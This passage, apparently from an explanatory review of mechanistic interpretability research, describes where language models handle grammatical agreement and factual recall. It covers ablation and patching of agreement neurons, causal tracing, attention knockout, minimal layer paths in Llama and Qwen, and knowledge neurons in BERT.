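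Psycholinguists call a noun between the subject and verb, such as "cabinet", an attractor, because people make more agreement errors when it differs in number from the subject. A model that had only learned which words tend to appear next to each other would often put "is" after "cabinet". Fully trained Pythia-1B gets about 95% of pairs right, and its errors occur where the attractor and the subject differ in number.

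### Two units in a recurrent network

Before transformers, language models were often recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep what they need later in a running state. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 experiment on an English network with 1,300 units. The experimenters removed one unit at a time and tested the network on sentences such as "The boy near the car smiles". Removing either of two units lowered accuracy towards chance, and no other unit had a comparable effect. One mattered only for singular subjects and the other only for plural ones. Neither mattered when no other noun came between the subject and verb, because many other units hold the number of the most recent noun.

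Lakretz and colleagues found a similarly sparse mechanism in an Italian network, for gender as well as number, and used it to predict a mistake. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", a network must keep track of "boys" until "know" and, in between, of "father" until "watches". They predicted that a network with only one small set of units for long distances would get the outer verb, "know", right and the inner verb, "watches", wrong. The Italian network fell below chance on inner verbs. Italian speakers also made more errors there but stayed above chance. This is better evidence for a location than ablation alone, because the researchers worked out the failure from the mechanism before they tested for it.

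### Ranking neurons by their effect on the verb

A transformer can use attention to look back at the subject, so it has less need to carry the subject's grammatical number forward word by word. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) searched for the neurons involved in agreement in several models, including XGLM, which predicts the next token as GPT-2 does, and multilingual BERT, which fills in a missing word. Judging by the totals they give, these neurons appear to be entries of the residual stream rather than hidden units of the MLP layers.

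They used a form of activation patching. For each neuron, they inserted the activation it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, then measured the relative change in y, the probability of the plural verb divided by that of the singular verb:

effect = (y after patching − y before) / y before

Within a language, the sets of 30 neurons with the largest effects for each type of sentence overlapped well beyond chance, for example between sentences with a prepositional phrase and sentences with a relative clause. The overlap was partial, and the effects followed a different pattern across the layers when the subject and verb were adjacent.

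To test whether the agreement neurons simply track words that often occur together, Mueller and colleagues ran the same search on frequent word pairs, such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", and on plausible descriptions, such as a red apple. The neurons with the largest effects in these searches had zero or near-zero overlap with the agreement neurons.

They also found that a model can contain strongly number-sensitive neurons even when its overall behavior doesn't reflect them. In multilingual BERT, patching the most effective set of neurons often raised the ratio several hundredfold, while patching all neurons together changed it very little. Many other neurons have weak effects in the opposite direction. A poor score on minimal pairs therefore doesn't show that a model lacks neurons for agreement.

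### Sixty-seven phenomena in seven models

Agreement is a small part of grammar, and these experiments don't show whether models use the same units for the rest of it. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They tested seven open-weight models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs of English sentences for each of 67 phenomena, grouped into 12 categories based on linguistic theory. A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

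The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers find the regions that process faces by comparing brain activity for faces and for other objects. For each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a model on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last token. They treated each entry as a unit, ignored the sign of its activation, and computed a t-statistic, which is high when the unit's activation differs a lot between the two groups of sentences compared with the variation within each group. They kept the top 1% of units. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a stream 1,600 numbers wide, that is 768 of 76,800 units.

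This procedure finds units whose activity depends on whether the model has processed the right or the wrong verb, not units that represent "plural". If two sentences have the same plural subject and differ only in the verb, a unit that marked plural subjects would be equally active at the end of both, so the procedure would not select it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

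The selected units were consistent across different sets of sentences. When the researchers split the 1,000 pairs for a phenomenon in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, averaged across models, compared with 1% for random selection. Units chosen on BLiMP, whose sentences are computer-generated, also overlapped significantly with units chosen on three other collections of sentences.

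For the ablation test, they used half of the pairs to select units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. They repeated this with different numbers of units, and with average activations instead of zero. The table gives the mean loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across all models and phenomena.

| Units removed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
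| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Intervening on the selected units does more damage in every row, but the margin is clear only when the researchers set a small number of units to zero. When they use average activations instead, which is usually a gentler intervention, only 2 of the 7.88 points lost are specific to the selected units. The effect also varies greatly between models. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.72, while the other five lost about 4 on average, including DeepSeek-7B, which lost less than 1. The phenomena with the most consistent units did not show the largest losses.

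Kryvosheieva and colleagues' main finding is that different kinds of agreement share more units with each other than with the rest of grammar. Pairs of phenomena shared on average 40% of their units within subject-verb agreement, 69% within determiner-noun agreement ("these keys", not "this keys") and 23% within anaphor agreement ("the girl hurt herself", not "himself"). Pairs from different agreement categories shared 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and the rest of grammar. Phenomena within other traditional categories, such as quantifiers and irregular forms, shared hardly any units.

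### A grammar module or familiar word patterns?

These results make it unlikely that the models contain a module for grammar in general. No unit in any of the seven models was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. A component specifically for agreement is more plausible.

But the units may instead respond to familiar sequences of words. "The keys are" is much more common than "the keys is", so the grammatical sentence in a pair will often be the more familiar one too. In one control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and repeated the selection on two halves of the data. The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what would be expected by chance. This rules out units that are simply erratic or very active, but it can't separate grammar from familiarity, because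 the random labels remove both differences.

In a second, more informative control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in each grammatical sentence with a random word of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd but not ungrammatical. On average, 13.33% of the agreement units also responded to these substitutions. The different kinds of agreement overlap slightly more than this, so the researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But the margin is narrow, and agreement shares more units with odd words than with other kinds of grammar. If those 13% are largely the same units that the three kinds of agreement share, much of the shared set may respond to any unexpected word.

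Mueller and colleagues found almost no such overlap. They selected far fewer neurons and chose them for their effect on the verb rather than for a difference in activity. This probably explains the cleaner separation, because activity at the end of a sentence can reflect surprise as well as grammar.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that Kryvosheieva and colleagues do not verify whether their units directly affect behaviour. Given their ablations, this is too strong as a general criticism, but it does apply to the overlap between units for different kinds of agreement, because each ablation removed the units for one phenomenon and tested that same phenomenon. A direct test would remove only the units shared by all three kinds of agreement and check whether all three fail while performance on sentences with odd words and on other kinds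 of grammar is unaffected.

### From the subject to the verb

Yao and colleagues traced how Pythia-1B carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb. They narrowed the route to one attention head and 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 MLP neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active for plural nouns, but only about as active for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns. The head, in layer 13 of 16 (counting from 0), copies the information about number to the position where the model predicts the verb. There the other eight neurons adjust the prediction, some towards the correct verb and some away from it.

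Setting all these components to their average activations reduced the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76. On the paper's scale, the circuit is therefore (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78% necessary. The correct verb was still about twice as probable as the wrong one, so the model has other ways to choose it. To measure sufficiency, the paper inserted the activations from the opposite prompt, which moved the gap from +3.48 to −2.29, or 83% of the distance to −3.48.

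Familiar word pairs are unlikely to explain these results, because the circuit also worked for new subjects and verbs. The researchers chose it using sentences with a prepositional phrase, like the one about the keys, but it was also 76% to 86% necessary in sentences with relative clauses and 73% necessary in examples from Wikipedia. It failed when the researchers added an adverb to their templates. Yao and colleagues do not regard it as the complete mechanism, and some of its neurons were hand-picked.

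The effect can be located more narrowly than the whole attention head. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output at this stage accounted for essentially all of the head's effect, and patching the other 255 dimensions did almost nothing.

The location also changed during training. Pythia-1B had learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, when two heads in the last layer carried most of the information. Later, the head in layer 13 carried most of it, although accuracy stayed high throughout. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the leading heads also changed after the model had learned the task. The location found in one trained model may therefore be due to chance in that training run, even if most models end up with some small set of heads for agreement.

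The ten subject neurons suggest that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) reached the same conclusion for the much smaller Pythia-70M in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few learned features. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. The "singular" features were less effective. The recurrent network of 2019, by contrast, had one unit for the singular and one for the plural.

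"Plural" was also split across several features. One seemed specific to plural nouns for humans, such as "children", and another affected the verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features on plural nouns that had no effect on the verb.

### Names and causes

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, looked for the neurons in GPT-2 XL behind two tendencies in language use that are not rules of grammar. The first, which psycholinguists call implicit causality, is that most people expect the reason to concern Gary in "Gary scared Anna because" but Anna in "Gary feared Anna because". The second is that people are more likely to take an invented name as a woman's if it ends in a vowel, such as "Pelcra", than if it ends in a consonant, such as "Pelcrad".

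They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log ratio between the expected and the unexpected answer, which estimates how much the neuron supports the expected answer. They summed these estimates over half of the test items, chose the 5 or 50 neurons with the highest totals, and set those neurons' activations to zero or doubled them on the other half.

Ablation had a clear effect on implicit causality. Removing the top 5 neurons reduced the average logit difference in favour of the expected pronoun from 0.60 to 0.24, and removing the top 50 reduced it to 0.04. Removing 50 random neurons left it at 0.57. Doubling the top 50 raised it to 3.47, a far larger change than removing them caused, so the neurons' contributions evidently do not just add up.

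For the invented names, removing the top 50 neurons reduced the difference from 0.51 to 0.03. But this test had only 16 pairs, and the original preference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), so it is uncertain whether the model had the ability in the first place. On a third task, which asked whether invented words such as "takete" and "maluma" named spiky or round shapes, GPT-2 XL showed no preference and ablation had no meaningful effect. Duan and colleagues infer that a model that lacks an ability also lacks specialised neurons for it. The experiment can't really show this, since ablation can only disrupt a preference that exists.

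The experiments also compared the 50 neurons for implicit causality only with random neurons, and they do not show whether those 50 matter for other uses of "he" and "she". Some may only strengthen a choice that earlier layers have made, much as the "an" neuron seems to.

### Across languages

A unit that handles agreement in general, rather than particular English words, might also handle it in other languages. Mueller and colleagues found that languages shared more agreement neurons in XGLM than chance would predict, but most of the neurons were specific to one language. They found little sharing in multilingual BERT.

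Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that their selection method also gave consistent units in Gemma for Russian and Chinese. Agreement was again among the most coherent categories, though not in every case. The agreement units for Russian overlapped with those for English by about 10%, while the overlap between Chinese and English was only about 2%, slightly above the 1% expected by chance. The low overlap for Chinese is not surprising. Chinese verbs do not change with the number of the subject, and much of what the Chinese benchmark counts as agreement is the choice of a classifier, a word that goes between a numeral and a noun and depends on properties such as the shape of the object.

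The researchers compared 90 languages on subject-verb agreement alone. The overlap ranged from zero, for example between Tamil and Breton, to 72% between Czech and Serbo-Croatian. Among the 57 languages with complete syntactic data, overlap was higher between languages with more similar syntax. But related languages also share many words, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of shared words from that of similar syntax.

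Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found more sharing between languages when they used sparse autoencoder features as their units. They examined the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, trained on 23 languages. For each language and each concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe and identified the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the studied languages that mark gender.

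When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' accuracy for Llama fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the drop. These results show only which features the probes depend on.

To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature to an artificial value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without altering the other two. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough, and the values often had to be much higher than any that occur naturally, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the probe also had no similar effect on the translation. The researchers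 suspect that a model may represent a grammatical concept in its input partly separately from how it produces that concept in its output.

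## Which layers take part when a model recalls a fact?

A model usually has to get facts about people from its weights. The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" does not contain the answer, although the German-sounding name helps. By contrast, the text is enough to choose between "is" and "are" for the subject "keys", because the word's form shows that it is plural.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple: a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). Two positions in the prompt matter most. The last token of the name is the earliest position where the whole name is available, and the model has to predict "German" at the final token, "is". Information about Merkel can get from the name to "is" only through attention heads. The model could look up her language before that transfer, in MLP layers at the name; during it, in the attention heads;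 or afterwards, in layers that act at "is".

### Blurring the name

The best-known evidence that the lookup happens before the transfer comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. For the Merkel prompt, the researcher adds enough noise to the embeddings of the name to obscure whom the prompt is about, which makes "German" much less likely. The researcher then restores the clean residual stream at one layer and one position at a time to see where this makes "German" likely again.

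Two differences in the probability p of the right answer summarise the result:

total effect = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

indirect effect = p(corrupted, one vector restored) − p(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged these across 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. The recovery peaked again in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction directly from the final vector at that position.

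At the last token of the subject, restoring the outputs of MLP layers alone recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention layers alone recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, with its largest effect around layer 32. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, so the MLP peak at layer 17 is the middle of a window from layer 13 to layer 22. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had almost no effect anywhere.

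A further experiment separates layers that process the subject from layers that only pass it on. The researchers again restored a clean vector at the subject, but froze the later MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. A low-layer vector therefore helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, and this processing is largely complete by the higher layers.

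Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties of that subject. These additions accumulate, and attention in higher layers copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, and tested this by rewriting facts in the weights of a single layer.

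Some facts don't follow the average pattern. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive position was "Windows", not the end of the name. When the model recalled where the noblewoman Madame de Montesson died, its answer seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame", so it may have been a guess based on her title.

Causal tracing also can't show why a restored vector brings back the right answer, because the noise obscures everything about Merkel and the clean vector brings everything back. A clean vector at layer 15 could restore "German" because it already contains her language, or because it identifies her and a later component supplies the language. Distinguishing these requires examining what the vector contains and which later components use it.

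### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information reaches the last position of a prompt. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Their method, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions across a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers than for the subject. In the Merkel prompt, information about "mother tongue" should therefore reach "is" in earlier layers than information about Merkel.

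Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position extract the attribute that fits the relation.

To test the enrichment step, the researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and measured what proportion of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The proportion was low in the embeddings and rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position in GPT-2 XL lowered the proportion at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention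 layers lowered it by less than 30%.

This measure captures association more than knowledge. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The results show that early MLP layers add related information to the subject's vector, some of which is wrong.

The evidence for extraction is more direct. In GPT-2 XL, the attention output at the last position, read with the logit lens, had the model's answer as its top word in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. MLP layers at the last position did this for 31.3%. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not simply copying the top word from the subject, and something in the transfer had to single out the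 answer.

The attention heads' weights may also store some facts. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone map a token of the subject to the attribute. Their method applies the weights to token embeddings, which only approximates what a head does with an enriched vector. If the approximation is roughly right, the model looks up some facts partly during the transfer, and the link from "Merkel" to "German" is not stored only in the MLP layers.

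Word order may affect which attributes the model retrieves at the subject. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes before the relation, so the vector at "Merkel" cannot depend on which attribute the prompt requests later, and it makes sense for the model to load many. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the layers at "Merkel" could in principle retrieve only her language. Information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject in both word orders, but this does not settle whether enrichment covers fewer attributes when the relation comes first.

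### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that individual attention heads are often much less selective than in Geva and colleagues' account, where heads extract only the attribute that the relation specifies. They studied 106 prompts with ten relations, mostly in Pythia-2.8B, and calculated how much each head adds directly to the logit of each possible answer. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could also split each contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

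Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation does. Subject heads promote the same attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt. One of them promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". In relation heads, the relation contributes more than ten times as much as the subject. These heads promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP layers at the last position mostly behave like relation heads, promoting all the sports or all the countries together.

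The right answer gets the highest logit because it is the only word that receives both kinds of contribution. In an invented version of the Merkel prompt, subject heads add 2 to the logits of "German", "Berlin" and "chancellor", and relation heads add 2 to those of "German", "English" and "French". "German" ends up with 4 and the other four words with 2 each. After the softmax, this lead of 2 makes "German" about 7.4 times as probable as each of the others, although either group of heads alone would leave it tied with two other words.

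Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6 (it is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 4 and 9, and −1.5 for 7), even though no single component tests for divisibility by 6.

The model's wrong answers fit this account. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the three highest-ranked words were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country with no special connection to the Colosseum, and Rome is connected to it but is not a country. We would not expect a mechanism that picked out only the requested attribute to rank either so high.

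The account also shows that causal tracing misses part of the recall process. Patching misses whatever the two runs have in common, and causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it cannot detect a head that responds only to "mother tongue". The two peaks that Meng and colleagues found therefore show only where information about the subject affects the answer.

Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism contributes overall, and they describe their boundary for mixed heads as somewhat fuzzy. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Chughtai and colleagues also suggest a link with the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The mechanism they describe starts from A and promotes B, and strengthening it does not help the model get from B to A. They regard this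 evidence as indirect. If they are right, a fact may have two locations in the model, one for each direction.

### Inside the early MLP layers

All of this work treats the enrichment of the subject as a step with an input and an output. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how the neurons in the early MLP layers carry out this step. They wanted to understand how a model can store and recall facts in superposition, with many facts sharing the same neurons. They chose a narrow task, naming the sport an athlete plays.

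Five successive MLP layers can look up the sport of most athletes in a filtered set without any attention between the layers. Researchers extracted these layers from a pretrained language model and gave them the sum of the vectors for the tokens in each athlete's name. A linear map then read the sport from the final layer's output with 86% accuracy.

The researchers could not explain how the five layers do it. They ruled out some simple hypotheses and learned more about why the problem was hard, but thought they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal.

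Facts may be harder to interpret than grammar because they don't follow general rules. A component that marks plural nouns can serve thousands of nouns, and researchers can recognise it by what those nouns have in common. But no rule connects "Michael Jordan" to basketball or distinguishes him from other Michaels and Jordans. The five layers are in effect a lookup table, and a network can memorise a table without using intermediate steps that people can interpret. There may be no description of the neurons much shorter than the list of athletes and their sports. *Fact Finding* does not prove this, and a better method might still find some structure. But since 2023 the paper has given researchers a reason to find out which layers a fact needs before studying what each neuron in them does.

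### The fewest layers that still give "German"

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a small set of layers that is enough for the model to recall a fact when only those layers process the name. The Merkel prompt is their example. They treated each layer as a whole, attention and MLP together, and tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 prompts each that the model answered correctly.

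They first use an operation they call lock to find how many layers need to process the name. To lock the name at layer 9, they copy its vectors from the output of layer 9 into every later layer. Attention heads at "is" can still read from the name's position in those later layers, but they only get the layer 9 vectors. If the model still predicts "German", the name needs no processing beyond layer 9. The earliest layer that passes this test is the end point for the search.

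The isolate operation tests a candidate set of layers below that point. It uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the model predicts "English". The name in this prompt has the same number of tokens and is in the same position. Suppose the candidate set is layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives the original embeddings of "Angela Merkel", as if there were no layers before it, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. At the name's position, the skipped layers receive what they received in the Bill Gates run, so anything a head at "is" picks up from them points to "English". If the model still predicts "German", processing Merkel's name did not require the skipped layers.

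Trying every subset of 32 layers would take over four billion runs for each prompt, so the researchers use a greedy search, which always takes the longest jump that works:

next layer = the highest layer, up to the end point, for which the isolated path still gives the right answer

In the paper's illustration, locking puts the end point at layer 9. A jump from the embeddings to layer 5 fails because it gives "English" instead of "German". The longest successful jump from the embeddings is to layer 4, and the longest from there is to layer 8. The search stops when it reaches the end point or when locking the latest layer on the path already gives "German".

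The researchers then repeat the search without a fixed end point, so the path can finish anywhere in the model. If this gives a different set of layers, they call it an alternative path. The table shows the averages. Path length includes the embeddings as one step.

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
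| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Most primary paths end early, although a few reach layer 15 or 20. The great majority contain at least two layers besides the embeddings, and the average is about five in Llama and seven in Qwen. One layer is almost never enough, which agrees with Meng and colleagues' observation that restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect.

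The evidence that primary paths are non-contiguous is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1% do, and the rest are unbroken runs of layers from the bottom up.

The evidence is stronger for redundancy, the idea that a model can recall the same fact through several different sequences of layers. The second search found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. In about a third of prompts, joining the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one still gave the right answer.

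How deep the alternative paths go depends partly on the method. A search that always takes the longest jump tends to land in late layers once the end point is removed. Hochman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the Bill Gates activations, instead giving each skipped layer the most recent vector from the path. Path lengths stayed almost the same, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems fairly robust to the choice of method, but their location seems much less so.

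### What the paths do and do not settle

The search can also miss valid paths, as Hochman and colleagues acknowledge. A path is "minimal" here if no layer on it can be left out, but it may not be the shortest path. Suppose the longest first jump leads to layer 6, and the path must then include layers 7, 8 and 9. A shorter first jump to layer 4 might have allowed a direct jump to layer 9, giving a path of two layers instead of four. Because the search is greedy, it would never try the shorter jump. The researchers therefore treat the redundancy they found as a lower bound. They also do not know whether the model uses the deeper layers this way without intervention, or whether the alternative paths are leftovers from training.

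Other tests by Hochman and colleagues suggest that the successive steps are less cleanly separated. If the model finished enriching the name before it began extracting the answer, the later layers should need only the name's final vector. The researchers gave that vector to every layer after the end of the path and Bill Gates activations to every layer before it. Llama failed on 44.5% of its primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%. The final vector was still essential, since replacing it and everything after it at the name's position made the models fail more than 99% of the time. But in about half of the cases, the models also needed information that later positions had taken from the name in earlier layers. In about 15% of all paths, this happened as early as the first layer, which the researchers had not expected.

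Hochman and colleagues also looked for a stage that the literature usually places before enrichment, in which early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. GPT-2 splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so something has to combine the pieces. They inserted the vector from the last token of a name into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would write out the full name. It did so at some point on only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Either the model often recalls a fact without first forming a representation from which it could spell the name, or this test misses most such representations.

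The order of the relation and the name made no clear difference in either model, except in where Llama's paths ended. However, few prompts put the name first. The type of fact had no consistent effect either. Naming a continent sometimes took fewer layers than naming a company's headquarters, but the ranking of relations differed between the two models and between primary and alternative paths.

Experiments with noise, attention knockout and locked vectors, in models from different developers, all support the view that processing in the early to middle layers at the subject's position matters. The exact depth varies: the peak in GPT-2 XL is about a third of the way up, while the average primary path ends about a seventh of the way up in Llama and a little over a fifth in Qwen. Part of the gap may arise because the methods measure different things. Causal tracing finds the layer where a clean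 vector helps most, and locking finds the first layer after which the name needs no more processing.

Researchers agree less about whether attention or the MLPs in these layers are responsible for recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Qwen. Meng and colleagues had already observed that attention in the first layers at the subject was more prominent in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Hochman and colleagues' experiments cannot separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, because they move or replace the output of whole layers.

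None of these experiments identifies a single layer that holds a fact, and the results on minimal paths make it unlikely that most facts have one. It is also uncertain how much of the lookup happens before the transfer to the last position. When the model still answers "German" with Merkel's name locked at layer 5, the vector may already contain her language. Or the vector may only identify her, and an attention head in a later layer may supply the language, as some of the heads that Geva and colleagues found appear to do. In that case, the name would need no processing after layer 5, but part of the fact would still be in the weights of a much later layer.

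## Can one fact or one entity be tied to a few neurons?

The layers that help a model recall a fact contain tens of thousands of neurons, but perhaps only a handful matter for any one fact. Researchers had reason to expect this before they had much evidence about how models recall facts, because an MLP layer has nearly the same mathematical form as a lookup table.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, developed this comparison. They call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. Leaving out the constants, the layer computes

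FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, each row of K is one neuron's key, each row of V is its value, and f is the activation function. This is the usual formula for an MLP layer with new names for the weights. An ordinary lookup table returns the value stored under the one key that matches. An MLP layer compares the input with every key and returns the sum of all the values, each multiplied by how well its key matched.

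To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns more often concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

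The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next tokens, much as the logit lens does for the residual stream. They then checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. In the first ten layers it almost never did. In later layers the match rate rose to only 3.5%, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

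Single neurons also rarely determined their layer's output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron's value. A "memory" in this sense is a set of text patterns linked to a small change in the prediction, and need not be a fact. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what an MLP layer does.

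### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the key-value view to look for the neurons behind individual facts. They studied BERT-base, a model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons that fills in missing words, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For every neuron at the position of the blank, they computed an attribution score:

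Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ [∂P(α · w̄) / ∂w] dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer at a given activation. The method raises the activation from zero to w̄ in 20 steps and adds up the changes in probability. If it changes only this neuron, as the formula implies, the sum approximates P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability would drop if the neuron were silent. For example, if "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 without the neuron, the score is about 0.08. The score is therefore close to the effect of ablating one neuron at a time, and it has the same weakness, because two neurons that can stand in for each other may both score close to zero.

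A neuron can also support "Dublin" for reasons unrelated to Ireland, such as grammar. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small because the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each type of fact until the average lay between two and five.

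Changing the neurons gives better evidence. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. But a relative drop of 29% would only take the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to about 0.43, so much of what supports the answer must be outside these neurons.

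The neurons also seemed to respond to the fact and not just to the subject. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mention both the subject and the answer, hid the answer, and measured the neurons' average activation at the gap. It was 0.485, compared with 0.019 at a randomly hidden word in texts that mention only the subject. This difference doesn't show whether the neurons represent the fact or just promote the answer word, because the answer is the hidden word only in the first group. The individual examples are more informative. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital were most active in sentences that call Dublin the capital and much less active in one that calls it an iconic destination, although "Dublin" was hidden in both cases.

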